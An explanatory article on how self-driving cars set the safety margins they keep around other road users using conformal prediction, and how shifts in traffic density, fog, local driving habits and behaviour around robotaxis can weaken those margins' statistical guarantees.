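# Distribution shift and safety margins in deployed self-driving cars

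## How a self-driving car sets its distance from other road users

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. In the United States, the public can already hail self-driving taxis in ten cities, according to the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) by Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai.

A moving self-driving car continually has to decide how much room to leave around pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Because braking and steering take time and people keep moving, the car forecasts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. The forecast will be somewhat wrong, so the car keeps some extra distance, called the safety margin, to allow for the error. A developer can choose the margin by checking how far off past forecasts were in recorded driving. This works as long as people go on behaving as they did in the recordings. In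 denser traffic, in fog or in a city with other driving habits, they may behave differently, and the margin may then protect less often than the developer calculated.

### From sensors to a planned path

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and velocities, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts the paths of those objects several seconds ahead. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, adds localization, which works out where the car is.

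Most robotaxis carry several kinds of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each kind does in the company's cars. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures three-dimensional shape. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through the heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

The trajectory predictor, a learned model that predicts a road user's future positions from their recent movement, is the module that matters most for the margin. For example, *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of how to detect unfamiliar conditions in trajectory prediction, used ten-second driving scenes in which the model saw the first five seconds and predicted the next five. A pedestrian at ordinary walking pace covers about seven metres in five seconds, so a wrong guess about a turn or a stop can put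 the forecast off by several metres.

Newer systems separate prediction from planning less strictly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that a separate prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use well, and that end-to-end systems address this by training every stage to improve the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which a model learns end to end but still produces explicit objects and predictions that a separate layer can use to check each planned path. A margin is easiest to inspect when predictions exist as positions on a map. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands can be built without anyone specifying the margin as a number, and the car then keeps whatever distance its training produced.

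### How the planner uses the margin

Planners in research systems often choose the car's path by model predictive control (MPC). The planner takes the latest positions and forecasts of other road users and searches for the best short sequence of steering and acceleration commands that keeps the car outside a circle around each predicted position. The radius of each circle includes the safety margin. The car carries out only the first command, and then the planner repeats the process with new observations and forecasts. This happens several times during a manoeuvre, so a poor forecast for five seconds ahead usually gets corrected long before it matters.

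Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of taking that radius from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past errors into a margin. Their paper, *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, proves that the resulting plan is safe with a chosen probability. Later papers usually date it 2023. *When Environments Shift*, by Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), calls this approach Conformal MPC.

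The geometry is simple. Suppose the car must never come closer than 0.5 m to a pedestrian, and the safety margin is 1.15 m. The planner then keeps the car at least 1.65 m from the pedestrian's predicted position. If the pedestrian turns up anywhere within 1.15 m of the prediction, the true gap is still at least 0.5 m. If the pedestrian strays further than that, the promise lapses, though a collision need not follow: the pedestrian may have moved away from the car, or the planner may react in time. (These are distances between points. A practical system must also allow for the size of the car.)

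If the safety margin is too large, the planner may find no permitted path through a crowd, and the vehicle stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Computing the margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction gives the margin a stated coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the road user stays inside the predicted region. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method and its uses in robotics. In its usual form the recipe runs as follows:

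1. Split the recordings. Train the predictor on one part and hold back the rest, K cases, as calibration data.
2. Run the predictor on each calibration case and reduce the result to one error score, such as the largest distance between predicted and actual position. (Papers call this a nonconformity score.)
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an accepted failure rate d and take the score at rank (K+1)(1−d), rounded up. That score is the margin.

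With 99 calibration cases and d = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If errors in light traffic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 m, so that most are small and a few are large, the chance that an error exceeds m metres is e^(−m/0.5). This equals 0.1 when m = 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 m. The 90th smallest of 99 actual errors will typically differ from that figure by about 15 cm. The exponential distribution is only an example, and the method does not use it to set the margin.

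This method assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the K+1 places in the combined ranking, so when K is 99, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The coverage is the same even if the predictor is bad, because large errors on the calibration data produce a large margin.

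Higher coverage requires more calibration data and a larger margin. If the rank exceeds K, the recipe returns an infinite margin, so it requires at least (1−d)/d calibration cases, which is 9 for a failure rate of 10 percent, 99 for 1 percent, and 999 for 0.1 percent. In the light-traffic example, raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent doubles the margin to about 2.3 m.

The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. For any particular set of 99 calibration cases, the true coverage may be somewhat above or below 90 percent, and the formula in Lindemann and colleagues' survey implies a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, it shrinks to about 1 point. The recipe guarantees 90 percent over all situations together, so coverage could be higher for people walking straight ahead and much lower for people about to turn. A guarantee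 for every individual situation is impossible without further assumptions.

A car also needs protection at every moment of a manoeuvre, so in their planning study Lindemann and colleagues divided the allowed failure rate among the time steps. In one experiment they allowed a 5 percent failure rate over 20 steps, or 0.25 percent per step. With 2,000 calibration cases, the fifth-largest error at each step sets the margin, so the margin depends on a handful of extreme recordings. Some later planners avoid the division by scoring each recording by its single worst error over the whole period.

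In that experiment, with three simulated pedestrians, the predicted regions held for the whole period in 498 of 500 test cases, well above the 95 percent required. The surplus is a sign that the method is cautious, because dividing up the failure rate makes margins larger than necessary. Replanning at every step partly offset the effect of these larger margins, lowering the average penalty for a trip (mostly a penalty on speed) by 11 percent compared with following one plan from start to finish.

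The second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The planner looked five seconds ahead, replanned twice a second, and broke the distance rule in 1 of 100 runs. This result is encouraging, but it does not quite test the theorem, which requires a permitted path at every step. To keep the planner running, the researchers let it violate the constraint with a penalty, and they used the smallest of several available margins for each look-ahead time. In both experiments, the calibration and test cases came from the same simulated setting, so neither tested what happens when people change their behaviour.

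### What companies disclose about their margins

These guarantees cannot be assumed to hold for the robotaxis now on the road, because commercial fleets publish little about how they set margins. Motional writes that its system predicts the likely intent and path of tracked objects and uses these predictions to plan its motion. Waymo describes how its system goes from sensor data to predicted behaviour to candidate paths. Neither account gives a margin in metres or a method for calculating one, nor does Zoox's safety case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fleet uses conformal prediction, a formula based on assumed braking, learned behaviour or some mixture of these.

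Zoox says that a separate collision checker, with its own perception and algorithms, examines the planner's path and can intervene. Waymo says it has a comparable layer that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A margin that turned out to be too small would therefore not necessarily lead to a crash.

Zoox reports its safety as estimates of miles driven per collision, per injury and per death, which it compares with human driving. The estimates cover an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Even if accurate, they don't measure the distance the car keeps from a cyclist. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that autonomous vehicles have no federal performance standards, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

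### When people no longer behave as in the recordings

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions or behaviour on which developers trained and calibrated a system and those it meets in use. Rahaman and colleagues list traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the possible causes of shifts in the traffic around a car. Some of these causes, such as traffic density, can be measured while driving and used as a condition variable (which they call a nuisance parameter) that indicates which pattern of behaviour to expect.

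Poor visibility needs particular care because fog, for example, can both degrade what the car senses and change how people drive and walk. Radar helps with sensing, but it doesn't help the car predict how people will behave in fog. A car may locate a driver perfectly and still predict that driver's next move from recordings made on clear days.

Shifts also differ in what changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) sets out the standard distinction between covariate shift and concept shift, where X is what the system observes and Y is what happens next. In a covariate shift, the frequency of the observations, P(X), changes, but the chance of each outcome given the same observation, P(Y|X), does not. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. In the paper's traffic signal examples, a rise in traffic volume is a covariate shift because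 the signal controller detects fuller lanes more often than it did in training. It is a concept shift if the same number of waiting cars is now followed by very different traffic over the next minute.

For a self-driving car, a covariate shift means that familiar situations occur in new proportions. A predictor might have an average error of 0.3 m for people walking along the pavement and 1.1 m for people at crossings. Its overall average error is then 0.5 m if crossings make up a quarter of all cases and 0.7 m if they make up half, even though people walk the same way. A concept shift is a change in what people do in the same situation. For example, when pedestrians stand at the kerb and look at a car 30 m away, most might wait in the city where the data were recorded, while many step out in the new city. The old data are then more deeply misleading, because they include the situation but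 show the wrong outcome for the new city. A move to a new city could well bring both changes at once.

Density, fog and a new city are external shifts, meaning that the car doesn't cause them, but the car can also cause a shift itself. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this an interaction-driven shift and give the example of a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are poor evidence of what pedestrians will do when the car accelerates. The difficulty is circular because the margin shapes the car's plan, the plan influences the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's behaviour determines how large the margin should have been.

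The original Conformal MPC work avoided this problem by assuming that the car's actions do not alter how others move. Lindemann and colleagues considered the assumption approximately true for a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledged that it can fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. However, operators change how conservatively their fleets drive. Waymo reprogrammed its cars to be "confidently assertive", according to a radio interview in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), which also mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Pedestrians and drivers may respond differently to a more assertive car, and any margin calibrated on encounters with the earlier, more cautious one would then be based on out-of-date behaviour.

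## What traffic studies show about density, visibility and local driving habits

Traffic researchers measure how fast people drive, how closely they follow and which gaps they pull into, but they rarely measure the error of a trajectory predictor. The effect of a change in any of these driving behaviors on a safety margin depends on whether it moves the average, the spread or the extremes.

A shift in the average may do little harm if the predictor can detect it. When drivers begin to follow at 30 m instead of 20 m, the car's sensors measure the new distance and the forecast starts from it. A wider spread is worse because the margin comes from the largest errors in the calibration data. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed around zero and a margin covers 90 percent of them. If the standard deviation grows by half while the average stays at zero, the same margin covers only about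 73 percent.

### Free flow and congestion

The US government's NGSIM programme published some of the most widely used recordings of dense traffic, filmed from tall buildings beside two California freeways, I-80 near San Francisco and US-101 in Los Angeles. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, used the paths of about 16,500 vehicles to compare free and jammed traffic. They measured the time gap, which is the time between the leading car's rear bumper passing a point and the next car's front bumper reaching it. They also measured the time-to-collision, or how long a car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. Because time-to-collision becomes infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, they used its inverse, which is large when a crash is close.

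| Traffic | Speed | Mean time gap | Standard deviation of inverse time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | above 80 km/h | 2.0 s | 0.070 per second |
| Intermediate | 54 to 80 km/h | 1.9 s | 0.084 per second |
| Jammed | below 54 km/h | 2.6 s | 0.111 per second |

The most common time gap also rose, from about 1 s in free traffic to 1.5 s in jams. Drivers in a jam are still closer together in metres, since a 2.6 s gap at 8 m/s is 21 m and a 2.0 s gap at 25 m/s is 50 m.

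Congestion shifts the average. It also widens the spread, because cars keep catching up with one another and falling back. It is less clear whether this increases forecast errors in metres, because a slow car covers less ground in five seconds. In free traffic, a car was less than 5 s from hitting the one ahead in 0.8 percent of observations. That is frequent enough to matter for a 99.9 percent margin, though not for a 90 percent one.

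In *Understanding widely scattered traffic flows, the capacity drop, platoons, and times-to-collision*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing analyzed detector data from the left lane of the Dutch A9 between Haarlem and Amsterdam. The most common time gap between vehicles roughly doubled in congestion, while the distribution of times-to-collision hardly changed. They suggest that drivers lengthen their gaps when the traffic around them is unsteady. If drivers compensated this way everywhere, a change in traffic density would be a fairly benign distribution shift.

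The California figures suggest that it doesn't, and the equipment does not seem to explain the difference. Thiemann and colleagues calculated that roadside detectors miss about half of the critical times-to-collision in free traffic. But when they processed the California data as a detector would have recorded it, the contrast between free and jammed traffic grew. Location may matter more than equipment. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, a review of traffic physics, reports that drivers keep longer distances in congestion just upstream of a bottleneck, but not in an undisturbed stretch farther away. The A9 detector stood 1 km upstream of an on-ramp.

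Driver behaviour also changes unevenly as a road fills up. According to the review, time gaps vary little just before free flow breaks down and widely afterwards. In *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, almost one driver in four followed at less than 1 s, which leaves little more than the time needed to react. Such short gaps were most common in the transition between free and congested flow, and much rarer in congestion. The riskiest following thus seems to occur when traffic is heavy but still fast. A planner that used density as a condition variable would misjudge this risk if it modelled danger as always rising, or always falling, with density.

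The shape of the distribution of gaps between vehicles changes too. *Moment analysis of highway-traffic clearance distribution* (2017) reports that an exponential curve fits the gaps in free flow, while researchers have proposed other curves for transitional and jammed traffic. But the spread relative to the mean may stay similar. On a German motorway analysed in *ln(3)* (2026), the standard deviation of the gaps was 0.69 times their mean in free flow and 0.62 times in congestion.

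A car that changes lanes ends up about one lane's width from where a lane-keeping forecast would put it. In *Quantifying the Number of Lane Changes in Traffic*, Knoop, Hoogendoorn and colleagues counted about one lane change for every two kilometres driven on the M42 near Birmingham and the A270 in the Netherlands. The rate peaked just below the density at which free flow breaks down. Surprisingly, drivers moved into a lane more often as it filled up, perhaps because cars were swapping places. The data came from uncongested traffic, so they cannot show how far the rate falls in a jam.

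The gap a driver will accept depends heavily on the reason for changing lanes. *Purpose in the Machine* (2023), a comparison of traffic simulators, cites video measurements by Sun and Kondyli in which the mean gap was 14 m for forced lane changes, 16 m for cooperative ones and 33 m for free ones. In *Lane change behavior on motorways based on naturalistic trajectory data*, Hofinger and Fellendorf (2023) used drone recordings from Germany to estimate the critical time gap, where the curves for accepted and rejected gaps cross. The critical gap to the car behind in the new lane was 0.68 s for drivers who moved over to let someone merge and 0.9 s for drivers who had just merged and were moving over again.

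Dense traffic probably forces more lane changes. If so, small accepted gaps will become more common even if drivers perform each type of manoeuvre the same way, which would be a covariate shift. But density may not predict merging behaviour well at any particular ramp. *Modeling driver behavior during merge maneuvers* analysed merging at several freeway entrances over a wide range of flows and found no significant relation between merging behaviour and freeway flow, speed difference or any other single traffic measure.

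### The 2020 lockdowns

Comparing busy and quiet roads does not isolate the effect of density, because the time of day, location and purpose of the trip also differ. The lockdowns of 2020 came closer to an experiment, since traffic fell within weeks on the same roads.

Hughes, Kaffine and Kaffine, in *Effects of Vehicle Miles Traveled and Highway Speeds*, combined hourly detector data from highways in 42 California counties with highway patrol reports. Distance driven fell by about 22 percent. Average speed rose by 2 mph (3 km/h), or by 3 mph when they gave more weight to counties with more traffic. In some counties, peak-hour speeds rose much more, by 10 to 15 mph. Crashes fell by almost half, but the share that were severe rose by about 5 percentage points, or a quarter. Stiles, Kar and colleagues likewise linked lower volumes and higher speeds to more severe crashes in Franklin County,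 Ohio.

City streets changed even more. On the avenues of Midtown Manhattan, average daytime speeds were 108 percent higher in April 2020 than in February, according to *The Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Transportation Systems* (2020). The increase ranged from 22 percent on one avenue to 253 percent on another, so a correction that fit the district as a whole would have been badly wrong for some avenues.

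Much of this happened because queues disappeared. For a safety margin, it matters more whether drivers also chose to go faster than before on clear roads, and in Virginia they apparently did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared data from more than 500 speed counters there in March to June 2020 with the same months of 2019. Its *Pandemic lockdowns made rush-hour speeding, risky driving the new normal* (2022) reports that traffic fell by a quarter during the lockdown, while the share of vehicles at least 10 mph over the limit rose by 30 to 40 percent on every type of road except rural arterials. (If 10 percent of drivers went that fast before, 13 or 14 percent did so now.) The increase was largest in the weekday afternoon rush, at 63 percent.

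*How did the COVID-19 pandemic affect driver speed selection and crash risk* (Gupta, Bamney and colleagues, 2023) found that mean speeds rose by 2.2 to 2.4 mph on rural freeways in Michigan, where queues were presumably already rare. *Toward the "New Normal"* (2020) reported that school-zone cameras in New York issued 70 percent more speeding tickets per day in July 2020 than before the pandemic.

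The Virginia result concerns the fast end of the speed distribution, and the change seems to have lasted. IIHS cites national figures in which higher speeds persisted through 2021, after traffic had returned. Because of this concept shift, a car that used traffic density to predict drivers' behaviour would have treated conditions in 2021 as normal and applied its old margin to drivers who had changed.

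Seattle is the main exception. Weekday freeway travel there fell by more than half, but the share of vehicles speeding also fell, at every threshold the researchers used from 65 to 85 mph. *Traffic Performance Score for Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 on Urban Mobility* (2020) warns that the detectors averaged speeds over one minute, which can hide a single very fast driver. The detectors also averaged speeds before the lockdown, so averaging alone does not explain the fall in speeding, but the Seattle result describes ordinary speeds better than extreme ones.

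Faster traffic may also reflect a change in who was driving. In California, young people and men made up a larger share of the drivers in crashes during the lockdown, and alcohol was a factor more often. Al-Hussein, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Effect of COVID-19 on Driver Behavior and Road Safety*, avoided this problem by having the same 30 Malaysian drivers follow the same 25 km route in the same instrumented car before, during and after lockdown. On average, speeding violations rose only from 208 to 216, and the distance to the car ahead did not change notably. But the ten youngest drivers averaged 52 km/h instead of 47 km/h and steered aggressively about 16 percent more often. This result is only suggestive, because the group was small and the study made many comparisons, but it fits a pattern in which a minority of drivers change their behavior a lot while the average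 barely changes.

Older Americans, by contrast, sped less in 2020 than in 2019, according to *Driving, Social Distancing, Protective, and Coping Behaviors of Older Adults*. Commercial vehicles covered 20 percent fewer miles in the first five weeks of the US emergency, according to fleet-tracking data cited in *COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes*. Their miles driven above the speed limit nonetheless rose by 17 percent and their failures to stop at stop signs by 10 percent, while harsh braking fell by 54 percent. Because sudden braking is hard to predict, these vehicles may have become easier to forecast even as they broke more rules. In Greece and Saudi Arabia, however, harsh braking increased along with speed, as *Global impact of COVID-19 pandemic on road traffic collisions* notes.

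### Fog, rain and darkness

Defect investigators have examined how a car's cameras fail in glare and fog. The evidence on how people follow one another in fog comes mostly from driving simulators. In *Car following decisions under three visibility conditions and two speeds* (Broughton, Switzer and Scott, 2007), people followed a lead car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) or 22.4 m/s (50 mph), in clear air or in one of two densities of fog. At the higher speed, drivers in fog split into two groups. One group stayed close enough to see the lead car, and the other dropped back until they lost sight of it.

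The time gap to the car ahead may explain why the split appeared only at the higher speed. Rosey, Aillerie and colleagues simulated fog with visibility as short as 30 m in *Driver behaviour in fog is not only a question of degraded visibility*. At 13.4 m/s, a car 30 m ahead is 2.2 s away, an ordinary gap, so a driver can follow normally and still see it. At 22.4 m/s, it is only 1.3 s away, so the driver has to choose between keeping a comfortable gap and keeping that car in sight.

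The average describes such a split poorly. If half the drivers follow at 25 m and half at 75 m, the mean is 50 m, which might be the same as in clear weather, but nobody follows at that distance and the spread is much wider. A predictor trained on clear days would have had few examples of drivers in either group.

Drivers may gain something from following closely in fog. *The Influence of Fog on Motion Discrimination Thresholds in Car Following* tested the idea that a closer car makes it easier to detect when the gap is opening or closing. Boer, Caro and Cavallo (2007) built this idea into a computer model in *A Cybernetic Perspective on Car Following in Fog*. Under some conditions, the simulated driver perceived changes so much sooner at short range that the variability of the time gap shrank at least as much as the gap itself. The worst cases could still become more dangerous, because a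 driver who holds a short gap very steadily has little time left if the leader brakes for something the fog had hidden from both of them.

There is also an argument for a wider spread. Siebert and Wallis (2019) note that many studies have found drivers keeping a constant time gap across different speeds. To do this, a driver has to judge both distance and speed by eye, and the accuracy of the judgement depends on visibility. In fog or darkness, drivers whose preferred gap had not changed at all could thus end up scattered more widely around it. (The constant gap is itself only approximate, given the longer gaps that Thiemann and colleagues measured in jams.)

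Roadside measurements could show which effect dominates on real roads, where mistakes can be fatal. The overhead recordings used to study following and lane changes are poorly suited to this, because cameras on buildings and drones need clear air and enough light. It is therefore uncertain whether real drivers split into two groups as they did in the simulator, and the absolute distances measured in simulators deserve little trust.

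The effects of rain and darkness are even harder to isolate because other conditions change with them. Rain slows traffic and bunches it up, so a wet rush hour is also denser than a dry one. A simple comparison of wet and dry days attributes the whole difference to rain. Hughes and colleagues included heavy rain in their statistical model so that they would not mistake the effect of a wet week for an effect of the lockdown. Darkness comes with lighter traffic and a different mix of drivers. Developers can address this by comparing wet with dry, or night with day, at similar densities, but that requires far more calibration data than treating each condition separately. A safety margin that holds in rain and in congestion separately also may not hold when the two occur together.

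### Local habits

*INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) presents recordings from several countries on different continents, chosen so that researchers could study different driving cultures. The scenes contain many adversarial and cooperative manoeuvres, which makes them useful for testing whether a predictor can cope with contested situations, but less useful for estimating how often drivers in a given country refuse to give way. Differences in behaviour between cities are also hard to attribute, because the roads change along with the drivers, and a difference between two sites may come from the layout of the junction rather than the culture.

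Comparisons across separate studies have a similar problem. *ln(3)* compares its figure for the relative spread of gaps on German motorways, 0.69, with 2.09 for vehicles in the Chinese city of Chengdu. This large difference may not reflect a difference between the countries, because the Chengdu data come from connected vehicles on urban streets. If only some cars report their positions, the unrecorded cars between them will make the gaps look far more uneven than they are.

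Some driving habits are similar in different places. Thiemann and colleagues found that a lane change in California most often took about 3 s, counting only the time the car straddled two lanes, and noted that a 1978 study had reported the same figure for German highways. The California mean was 4.0 s with a standard deviation of 2.3 s, so individual drivers differed a great deal even though the typical value was the same in both places.

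Large-scale traffic patterns can be similar even where driving habits differ greatly. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) tracked vehicles from the air in mixed traffic that did not keep to lanes. Waves of congestion moved backwards through it at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, much as they do in orderly traffic. Developers can't tell from such aggregate measures alone whether their old calibration data still applies, because a vehicle that ignores lanes can move into spaces that a predictor trained on lane-keeping drivers would forecast as empty.

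Yielding and pedestrian crossing probably matter most to a robotaxi in a new city, and motorway data cover neither. To put invented numbers on the earlier example of pedestrians at the kerb, if 5 percent step out in one city and 20 percent in another, a margin that covers only those who wait will cover 95 percent of pedestrians in the first city and 80 percent in the second. Researchers also test predictors on recordings from unfamiliar cities to measure how much accuracy is lost.

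### How people drive around automated cars

Drivers may also develop habits specific to self-driving cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews the experiments, most of which were small. Soni and colleagues tested 18 people, who accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an automated car but showed no significant difference in car-following behaviour overall. Mahdinia and colleagues tested nine people and found that following an automated car could make traffic more stable. In field trials by Zhao and colleagues, people responded differently to an automated car only when they could recognise it as one. If that is right, the effect depends on how noticeable the sensors and markings are, and it could fade or grow as a city gets used to robotaxis.

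Studies of larger datasets from public roads have produced mixed results on how people drive behind automated cars. *FollowNet* (2023), a benchmark for car-following models, reports that the Lyft dataset has more than 170,000 scenes of people following automated cars or the reverse, while researchers extracted 1,440 following events from the Waymo Open Dataset. Using the Lyft data and NGSIM, Zhang and colleagues found that people kept shorter and less variable time gaps behind automated cars than behind human drivers. The two datasets come from different roads and years, so automation may not account for all of the difference. Using Waymo data, Wen and colleagues also found shorter gaps, but more volatile driving.

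Even analyses of the same experimental data conflict. Rahmati and colleagues reported that people who followed an automated car kept shorter headways and varied their speed more. Zhang and Talebpour fitted a different model to the same data and concluded that drivers became less uncertain. The average gap behind an automated car appears to shrink in most studies, but it is not known whether the gaps become more or less variable. A shorter gap also makes it riskier for the automated car to brake hard for a hazard in front, such as a pedestrian.

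The best evidence about extremes comes from cut-ins. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used about 26,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each roughly nine seconds long. They found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.6 m ahead of Waymo cars and 9.6 m ahead of human drivers. Gaps were under 10 m in 68 percent of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 52 percent of those ahead of human drivers. In cases with similar speeds, the gaps still differed by 1.7 m.

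Cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars were more threatening on average than those ahead of human drivers, but only 9 percent of them left a gap of less than 5 m, compared with 14 percent ahead of human drivers.

Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car were usually travelling faster than it was, and in 91 percent of cases the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest, based on the higher speed, that some drivers deliberately exploit a car they expect to give way. This is doubtful, because pulling in close ahead of a slower car is less dangerous than the distance alone suggests, since the gap then grows. The researchers also acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more room in front, which could change how drivers cut in even if their attitudes stay the same.

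The data also have problems. The reported median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.1 m, which is larger than the median gap at entry. It should not be larger, because the entry is part of the lane change. Chung and colleagues, who analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset, warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies and present their work as a method, not as a basis for conclusions about drivers.

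Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners add at least 2 m of longitudinal buffer, to match the shift in the median. This may be a sensible precaution, but the median is the wrong basis for a safety margin. A developer would need the distribution of forecast errors during cut-ins, particularly the largest errors, and would need to measure it again after changing the buffer, because more room in front of the car may lead more drivers to cut in.

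## Why a margin calibrated on old data loses its guarantee

A conformal margin's guarantee assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked together with the calibration errors. The rest of the proof is counting, so this assumption is the step that a distribution shift breaks.

### The proof and the step that fails

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the guarantee in several ways in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. One of the proofs is short and can be followed using the earlier example of 99 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, assuming that no two errors are equal.

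1. Write each of the 99 calibration errors on a slip of paper, add a slip for the new error, and shuffle. Nothing on the 100 slips shows which one is new.
2. Under exchangeability, each slip has the same chance, 1 in 100, of being the new one.
3. The new error therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest.
4. If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller, so it lies below the 90th smallest calibration error, which is the margin. If it is not, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller, and it exceeds the margin.

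Coverage is then exactly 90 percent, and ties between errors can only raise it. Step 4 matters because the developer has to fix the margin before the new error exists.

Dense traffic can break step 2. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in dense traffic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m. Large errors are now more typical of the new case than of the calibration cases, so a slip with a large number on it is more likely to be the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that each slip's chance is proportional to the ratio of the new probability density to the old one at that value. In this example, a slip that reads 2.3 m is about 3.7 times as likely to be the new one as a slip that reads close to zero. Step 4 still holds, but the 90 in step 3 is too high. (A developer who knew the ratio could correct for it by weighting the calibration cases.)

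Step 2 can fail on the first day a margin is used, even if the weather and the city haven't changed. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that developers typically train the predictor on data from a planner that ignores prediction error. Adding the margin can therefore itself cause an interaction-driven shift.

### From 90 percent to 80.7 percent

The light-traffic margin was 1.15 m. In dense traffic, the chance that an error exceeds it is e^(−1.15/0.7), or 19.3 percent, nearly double the original 10 percent. Coverage therefore falls from 90 to 80.7 percent. Restoring 90 percent coverage requires a margin of 0.7 × ln 10, or about 1.61 m, which is 46 cm more.

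More data from light traffic would not help. It would bring the margin closer to 1.15 m, which is correct only for light traffic.

The same shift does more damage, in proportion, to a stricter target:

| Target coverage | Margin from light traffic | Coverage in dense traffic | Increase in failures | Margin needed in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 m | 80.7% | 1.9 times | 1.61 m |
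| 99% | 2.30 m | 96.3% | 3.7 times | 3.22 m |
| 99.9% | 3.45 m | 99.3% | 7.2 times | 4.84 m |

A strict margin lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where the traffic in the old data and the traffic the car now meets differ most in relative terms. If coverage falls from 99.9 percent to 99.3 percent, the margin fails in about one case in 140 instead of one in 1,000.

Denser traffic can also reduce coverage, even if no road user becomes harder to predict. Rahaman and colleagues score each scene by its largest error across all road users and times, which is larger on average when there are more road users. Suppose the calibration scenes each contained five pedestrians, the new scenes each contain ten, and the errors are independent. A margin that covered all five pedestrians in 90 percent of scenes will cover all ten in only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

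None of this shows that real forecast errors grow with density. If they shrink in slow traffic, the old margin will be larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

### How far coverage can fall

Rahaman and colleagues write that the guarantees "collapse" once a shift occurs. The developer can no longer promise 90 percent coverage, though actual coverage may fall a lot, a little or not at all. If the developer can put a limit on how different the new errors are from the old ones, they can also bound the loss of coverage.

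Take the simplest case, in which the calibration errors come from one distribution and the new error comes, independently, from another. Hold the margin fixed at any value. "The error is no larger than the margin" is then a single event. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, so coverage can change by at most that distance. This is true for every value the margin might take, and therefore also on average over calibration sets. In symbols, with d as the accepted failure rate and TV as the total variation distance between the two error distributions:

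coverage in the new conditions ≥ 1 − d − TV

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) proves this bound in a few lines. In the running example, the two distributions differ most in the share of errors above 0.59 m, which is 30.8 percent in light traffic and 43.1 percent in dense traffic. The total variation distance is the difference, 12.3 percentage points, so the bound guarantees coverage of at least 77.7 percent. Actual coverage is somewhat higher, at 80.7 percent, because the distributions differ less at 1.15 m than at 0.59 m.

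Barber and colleagues had already proved a more general result, which doesn't require the cases to be independent or the calibration cases to share a distribution. This suits driving data, because a fleet collects its recordings over months in which traffic changes, and consecutive recordings resemble one another. The bound depends on how much the distribution of the whole sequence of errors changes when the new case is swapped with a calibration case. If the cases are exchangeable, the distribution stays the same. Otherwise, coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the original and swapped distributions, averaged over the calibration cases.

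The more general bound can be looser because a swap alters two places in the sequence. With independent cases, the distance for each swap can be as large as 2TV − TV². In the running example that is 23 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee to about 67 percent. The simpler bound is therefore better for a single shift between old and new conditions.

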